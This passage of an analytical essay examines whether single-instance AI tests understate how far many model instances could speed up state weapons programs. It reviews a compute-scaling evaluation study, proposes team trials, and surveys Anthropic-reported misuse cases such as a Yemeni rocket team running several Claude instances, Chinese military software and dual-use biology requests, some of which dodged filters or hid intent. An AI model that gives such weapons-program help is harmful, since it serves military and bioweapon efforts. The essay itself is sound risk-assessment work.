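McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how much a test's limits matter, though not for weapons work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers models from OpenAI and Anthropic on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, general expert knowledge and cybersecurity. The researchers ran six models on the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity and used earlier cybersecurity results for an overlapping group,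 making 12 models in all.

The researchers raised the token limits far above the usual ones. The table shows three examples.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Limit in the study (tokens) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 10 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 78 times |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 625 times |

When a run grew too long for the model to hold in memory, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the model received feedback on whether each answer was right, and in the other it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Each model ran every task five times in each condition.

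Larger budgets substantially improved results in cybersecurity, on FrontierMath, on Humanity's Last Exam and on TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. Gains elsewhere were weaker. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. A test with a small fixed budget may therefore understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

Allowing repeated submissions helped on every benchmark. Learning whether an answer was right mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. A weapons program would get this kind of help only where it had a way to check answers.

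McFadyen and colleagues advise evaluators to report how performance changes with compute, to state their other choices of method, and to compare generations of models over the same wide range of compute budgets. Readers can learn more from a performance curve than from a single score. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't found the model's limit, and readers can roughly estimate what a state could get by spending more on compute.

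The study only partly supports the argument about thousands of instances, because most of its extra compute went into longer runs by one instance. The researchers also tested dividing the same total budget among several runs. This worked best on benchmarks of separate questions and worst on tasks where the model has to keep working in one environment, such as a software project. Much of a weapons program's work is of the second kind. But a state could increase its total budget, and the runs in the study didn't share or review one another's work, so the result doesn't show that an organised group would fail.

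Some of the benchmarks were small, with 12 problems for FrontierMath and a single simulated network for one of the cybersecurity tests. The newest model in the study dates from April 2026. The researchers also used deliberately simple methods, so better methods would probably get more out of the same models.

### When one failure is evidence about a thousand

Defenders of single-instance tests can reply that a weapons program lacks judgement, and that copies of one model share the same gaps in judgement. A thousand instances can't tell a promising approach from a hopeless one if a single instance can't. Testing one copy would then reveal most of what matters about all of them, and would cost far less than testing them together.

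This is right when an instance fails for the same reason every time, when more compute or feedback doesn't help, and when nobody in the program can supply what is missing.

Anthropic's evidence on new ideas partly supports using one instance's failures to predict those of many. Mythos 5.1 tended to arrive at the same design however people prompted it, and its gaps in ideas and knowledge remained after persistent effort. A thousand copies would probably have produced variations on that design. A failed software repair is much weaker evidence that the next attempt will fail.

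The third condition holds for a small program without experienced staff, but not for a moderately resourced one. A test that gives the instance no expert help is weak evidence of what experts in a moderately resourced program could do with it. Anthropic's red-teamers found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while other users carried those errors into later steps.

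Single-instance and small-group tests can also warn of general progress. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. By June, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could give them significant uplift. The tests and the experts had detected a large change over four months without anyone running a thousand instances, but they couldn't turn it into an estimate of months saved.

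### Whether any result could refute the argument

Tests can't disprove the general claim that many copies of a model might speed up a weapons program even if one copy scores badly. If a thousand copies also do badly, supporters of the claim can say that ten thousand would do better. A claim about a particular model and program is easier to test.

Suppose someone predicts that 1,000 instances would let a moderately resourced program finish at least 20% sooner. Several results would count against that:

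- Teams doing a similar but harmless project finish no sooner with 1,000 instances than with ten, or than with the same money spent on hired staff.
- Staff spend as long directing and checking the instances as the instances save them.
- Individual tasks get faster, but the project's finishing date doesn't move because the time was going to physical work.

Premise 5 could be false even if the prediction were right. To test it, researchers could give several models the usual single-instance tests, then measure how quickly teams using each model finish a project. The premise would be weakened if test scores closely tracked team speed, and supported if they did not and some low-scoring models helped teams a great deal.

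Supporters should say beforehand which projects and how many instances they would accept as a fair test. Developers should also name in advance a result that would change their minds, which could avoid Mowshowitz's complaint.

### Team trials on a harmless project

The most direct test would give teams a project with the same structure as a weapons program but a harmless result, such as designing and building an unusual scientific instrument. The project would need calculation, software, purchasing, workshop time and repeated physical tests. Researchers would randomly assign teams to work with no AI, a few instances, a thousand instances, or extra people hired for the same money.

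The number of teams needed depends on how much their finishing times vary. For two groups, a standard approximation is

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2,$$

where $n$ is the number of teams in each group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the finishing times and $\delta$ is the difference that researchers want to detect. It gives them an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% level of significance. If finishing times vary by 25% and the researchers are looking for a 20% saving, each group needs 25 teams.

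Generous and colleagues assumed that an expert costs $20,000 a month. At that rate, a team of ten working for six months costs $1.2 million, and fifty such teams cost $60 million, not counting equipment or AI. Fifty teams of five working for one month would cost $5 million, but a project that short would leave out most of the delays that make real programs slow.

The results of long trials also go out of date. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, 5.1 in September and 5.2 in November, so a six-month trial begun with Mythos 5 at its release would have ended with that model two versions behind. Volunteer teams also don't work under the secrecy, sanctions or political pressure of a weapons program.

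Existing examples lack most of these features. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), Fable 5.2 worked with the circuit-board maker Diode to design a voice-assistant hub, a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, and all three devices worked without electrical changes. This result is encouraging evidence about AI and physical engineering, but without a team doing the same work unaided, it doesn't show how much time the AI saved.

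Researchers would also have to choose a project whose solution the model didn't already know. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that after Anthropic announced that its AI had made a biological discovery by itself, a University of Copenhagen scientist said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched their work. A model that has seen the answer could look far more useful in a test than it would be on unfamiliar work.

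### Varying the number of instances

Researchers could learn a lot for less money by giving the same project to AI groups of different sizes, without human participants. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a suitable project, rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem so that a computer could check it. A thousand agents finished in 30 hours, according to Mediasat, while an earlier research version of Claude had needed 11 days. Another team of more than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days.

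These results measure how long very large groups of agents took to finish, but they don't show how much the number of agents mattered. The proof took about a ninth of the time it had taken the earlier version, and some or all of that speedup could be because the model was better. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run the same model with different numbers of agents, say 100 and 1,000.

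If $N_1$ instances take time $T_1$ and a larger group of $N_2$ takes $T_2$, the benefit of adding instances is

$$b = \frac{\log(T_1/T_2)}{\log(N_2/N_1)}.$$

A $b$ of 1 means that ten times as many instances finish in a tenth of the time, and a $b$ of 0 means that the extra instances save no time. If 100 agents took 120 hours to complete the proof and 1,000 took 30, $b$ would be about 0.6. Researchers would need to test more than two group sizes, because $b$ is likely to fall as groups grow and coordination and checking take up more of the time.

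At the earlier assumed rate of 50 tokens a second, a thousand instances of Fable 5.2 would write about $216,000 worth of text in 30 hours, and what they read would add to the cost. A large developer or a government could afford to repeat the test several times. Very small groups of instances are harder to include because they would take much longer. If the work divided perfectly, one instance would need 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years.

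Previous studies of group size used at most a few dozen agents. Larger studies would be most useful on projects without a proof checker, where shared errors and poor judgement do the most damage. But a test without people would not measure how fast a program's staff could absorb the results.

### Measuring time to completion

Many existing trials could measure the time AI saves. Researchers could give the same job to a second team without AI and time both teams, instead of asking graders to estimate how long the plan would have taken without AI. This would roughly double the cost of paying participants. Both teams would have to meet the same standard before stopping, because otherwise one might finish faster only by doing worse work.

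Researchers should report the share of teams that had finished by each date, so that the results include teams that never finish. They should also record when people were waiting for a part or a machine, to show whether desk work was on the critical path.

### Tests by cleared government staff

Private researchers can't always tell which advice about nuclear and some other weapons is right, because the facts they would need are secret. Government staff with security clearance know more about the real sequence of work and where earlier programs lost time. They could build reference schedules, test models on the steps that mattered and tell the developer only the overall result. Anthropic has worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration since 2024 to assess nuclear risks from its models.

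There are few such staff, and testing AI takes them away from their own work. They would also need the newest models on secure computers, which American national laboratories have found hard to arrange. Since the details would have to stay secret, outsiders, and possibly the developer, would have to take the result on trust.

A designer with 20 years' experience may gain little from a model that would greatly help a less advanced program, so tests with such experts could understate the risk. Governments could instead recruit capable scientists who have clearance but no weapons experience, as Livermore did for the Nth Country Experiment, and give only some of them AI. Like that experiment, though, such a study could take years and would cover only work on paper.

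## How weapons developers have been found using AI

AI developers can also learn how useful AI is to weapons programs from how people already use their models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes six cases involving conventional weapons and five involving biological research that could help someone develop a weapon. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, not typical ones. None of the 11 involved its Fable or Mythos models.

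### Conventional weapons

The case closest to the weapons argument comes from northern Yemen, where a team was working on a guided rocket and two other missile projects. The team used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several instances at once. It assigned one to write code, another to do research, and a third to review the first one's code. Anthropic compares this to a lead delegating work on a small engineering team.

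Anthropic doesn't name the group. Volz writes in the New York Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context points to the Iran-backed Houthi militia. The Houthis govern much of northern Yemen, so their weapons program is more like a small state's than a terrorist cell's.

The team test-fired a guided rocket, and the test appears to have failed. Within hours, the team asked Claude to work out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the team fielded a working weapon. The code may not have caused the failure, since rockets fail for many reasons and Anthropic saw little of the program beyond the software. But having one AI instance review another's code has limits, because the team still needed a launch to find out whether the rocket worked. A faster diagnosis could have brought the next launch forward, but Anthropic doesn't report whether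 Claude sped it up.

Banning the team's accounts took away its AI labour, but the team had already used that labour to build simulation tools that run without Claude.

Claude helped a user in China write a specification for an anti-torpedo system, a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, and a comparison with American systems based on public information. After each draft of the proposal, the user had Claude play a hostile expert reviewer, then used the criticisms to improve the next draft. Anthropic thinks the user had links to a defence manufacturer that hoped to supply the Chinese navy, but couldn't identify a particular organisation.

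Anthropic says this sped up both the paperwork and the usual cycle of human review, but doesn't say by how much. The repeated reviews could make the proposal more convincing without making the system more likely to work. Certification and operational testing would still have followed if the manufacturer had approved the proposal.

Another user in China, whom Anthropic links to military research institutions, used Claude to build about 16 software modules for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. The user took the software through 12 versions and so presumably found the help worthwhile, which is some evidence that the work was acceptable. But the software's predictions could have been wrong in all 12 versions without real measurements to check them against.

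In the first of the remaining three cases, a freelance team in Russia wrote drone software, tested it in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. In the second, the leader of a three-person team in China that wrote intelligence briefings had Claude gather public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers. In the third, a self-described purchasing manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, draft tender documents and collect prices for roughly 40 items per tender, which would otherwise have taken a clerk a lot of time. Purchasing is routine, but it can affect when a program finishes more than programming does, because a workshop can't start without its parts.

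These cases support the premise that weapons programs contain ordinary technical labour that AI can do. In the cases of hands-on development, the users already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and they had Claude do the programming and writing. An AI company sees only the work that people bring to its models, so it can't tell from its records how much of each program consisted of such work, or how much of the program was held up by other things.

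### Biological research

Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries in the five biological cases. It says the researchers were working scientists and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. Their research was dual-use, meaning the same knowledge could help people develop either a treatment or a weapon.

| Subject of the research | Work the users wanted from Claude |
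|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | A grant application, which Anthropic's filters blocked, and later editing of research documents |
| Bird flu | Literature, study planning, data analysis and editing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A complete grant application |
| Animal venoms | A catalogue of venom components and software for designing new ones |
| Toxins | Computational redesign and quarterly progress reports |

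The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology confined the work to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are in its weakest class of models. Anthropic examined the exchanges and judged that the help was mainly clerical and gave limited uplift.

This is some evidence against the weapons argument, because a large volume of work from weak models helped little overall. It also fits the view that tests of a single instance predict how useful a model will be, since these models had done poorly on tests of expert biology. But Anthropic's knowledge of the models' limits may have influenced how it judged the exchanges. A program with hundreds of scientists could also use far more clerical help than one researcher can.

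Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft the orthopoxvirus application, including its main hypothesis, experimental design and statistics. Suppose a scientist would have needed a month to write it, the funder takes six months to decide, and the experiments take two years. The AI would then save almost all the work of writing but shorten the 31-month project by only about 3%.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. Claude's contribution to the dual-use work ranged from organising documents to speeding up the research itself. This search gives a better idea of typical use than the chosen cases do, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 efforts were dual-use or how much faster any of them went.

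A project is harder to recognise when the work is spread over many sessions, because a single request often reveals little about it. The Moscow purchasing manager's requests for prices and suppliers each looked mundane, but together they formed a purchasing operation for Russian government and defence customers. Under the weapons argument, tests of a single AI instance similarly reveal little about what many instances could do together.

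### Whether the biological research was for weapons

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense responsible for nuclear, chemical and biological defense, read Anthropic's findings before publication and told the New York Times that they were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the findings were real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

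Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Klein still found the research concerning because a military institution was going to carry it out.

Other scientists doubted that the cases involved weapons. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, argued that many, perhaps all, of the experiments were basic biology, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, said nobody could tell from Anthropic's account whether or how the research related to a state weapons program. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* reports that Koblentz would want to know about the researchers' publications, funding and institutions, and any other evidence that the country had an active program.

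Wain-Hobson argues in *Anthropic Park* that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today is to threaten or cause harm, and complains that the sceptics ignored the users' efforts to hide who they were. But Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned, so an innocent scientist there would also have had to hide in order to use it. This restriction doesn't explain why the toxin researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague, though researchers can have other reasons for secrecy.

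Even a weapons program's scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points out that most of Biopreparat's researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because their managers hadn't told them the program's overall goal.

Weber's description is stronger than the public evidence supports. The biological cases show that scientists linked to states want AI help with dual-use research, and that some get it. The Yemeni rocket project and the Chinese anti-torpedo and electronic-warfare projects are better evidence about weapons programs, because the work was clearly military, even though some users tried to disguise it.

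### The number of instances

The Yemeni team managed only a few instances at a time. By comparison, Anthropic's biology laboratory had 950 agents search DNA data for 21 hours, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic describes nothing on that scale in the weapons cases, so those cases don't show that a program can direct and check thousands of instances.

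In one of Anthropic's fraud cases, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating-app profiles, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. This shows that people can obtain a great deal of AI labour without Anthropic's authorisation. But the company didn't have to combine the conversations into one product, and a clumsy message in one did no damage to the others.

A state that wanted thousands of instances for secret work would have good reason to run an open-weight model on its own computers. The electronic-warfare developer already had a model on an internal network and connected the software to it. Anthropic can't see what happens on such a network, so the lack of a large weapons case in its records is only weak evidence that none exists.

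### Whether AI saved any time

Anthropic had no similar teams working without AI to compare with these users, and it doesn't estimate how much sooner any weapon would be ready. Outsiders also can't tell whether the Yemeni team could have hired programmers to do the same work.

Wain-Hobson quotes Marc Eloit, a virologist retired from the Institut Pasteur, as saying that none of Anthropic's examples would have been impossible without AI, although AI puts such methods within reach of more people. This is a good objection to the claim that AI gave these researchers a new ability, but a weaker one to the claim that AI speeds up such work, because a program that could do the work without AI might still do it faster with AI.

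Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks the net effect of today's chatbots on biological risk is relatively limited, according to Enikos' *New York Times*. He expects this could change as models designed specifically for biology improve. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London sees the more immediate risk in organisations that already have laboratories and trained staff. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, she says that AI amplifies their existing expertise without removing the need for it. Her view is close to the weapons argument, but both she and Endy are giving expert judgements rather than measurements.

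Anthropic published *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) on the same day as the cases. The paper tests models on intelligence work and weapons software in simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that the tests don't measure uplift directly. It expects AI to help states that are short of analysts or engineers, but thinks a lack of materials will still hold many of them back. It says a critical question for future research is whether AI can help overcome that lack.

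The models in these tests worked alone. Anthropic found that the weaker ones failed mostly because of mistakes that a human partner could help correct using web research and real-world tests. This supports the idea that instances below expert level are more useful to a program with competent staff than their scores suggest, although Anthropic didn't test such partnerships.

The clearest sign that AI saved labour comes from surveillance. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Chinese religious-affairs intelligence unit that shrank from many teams of analysts to one office and now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If the investigations are as good as before, AI has replaced a lot of government desk work. But surveillance work can be finished on a computer, and the Yemeni team also had to build and launch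 a rocket.

### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Almost all the details of these cases come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't inspect the conversations. WDBO notes that Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public when it published the cases. Its commercial interests could have led it to exaggerate the cases or play them down, because they make Claude look powerful and Anthropic vigilant, but also show a militia using Claude to work on missiles.

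Experts had questioned an earlier Anthropic account, published in November 2025, of cyberattacks that Claude had largely carried out. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Tim Mitchell, a researcher at the security company Sophos, inferred that the attackers had used existing tools, and that an AI agent had replaced the person who would normally operate them and worked much faster. That makes the attack less novel, but doing familiar work faster is how many AI instances below expert level would be expected to speed up a weapons program.

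There is independent evidence that people working on weapons use other companies' models too. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), University of Cambridge researchers found in July 2026 that the militant group Boko Haram had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including for weapons engineering. Boko Haram is not a state, so little can be inferred from the finding about what a program with its own laboratories would gain.

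Other reports concern people looking for knowledge they lacked. Google told the BBC that someone had tried to get Gemini to provide a complete guide to making biological weapons. Police in India investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others used chatbots to look for information about a poison, but Digi24 reports that it isn't clear whether the answers helped. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service, has warned that AI could make biological weapons easier for terrorists to obtain. None of this is evidence about whether AI would help a state's existing experts finish a weapon sooner.

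Governments and United Nations panels have traditionally learned about weapons programs from recovered hardware and public sources. They could combine that evidence with AI companies' records. If investigators found code from the Yemeni team's sessions in a recovered rocket, they would know the AI's work had gone into a weapon. The dates of successive versions might show whether the team's progress had sped up after it began using Claude.
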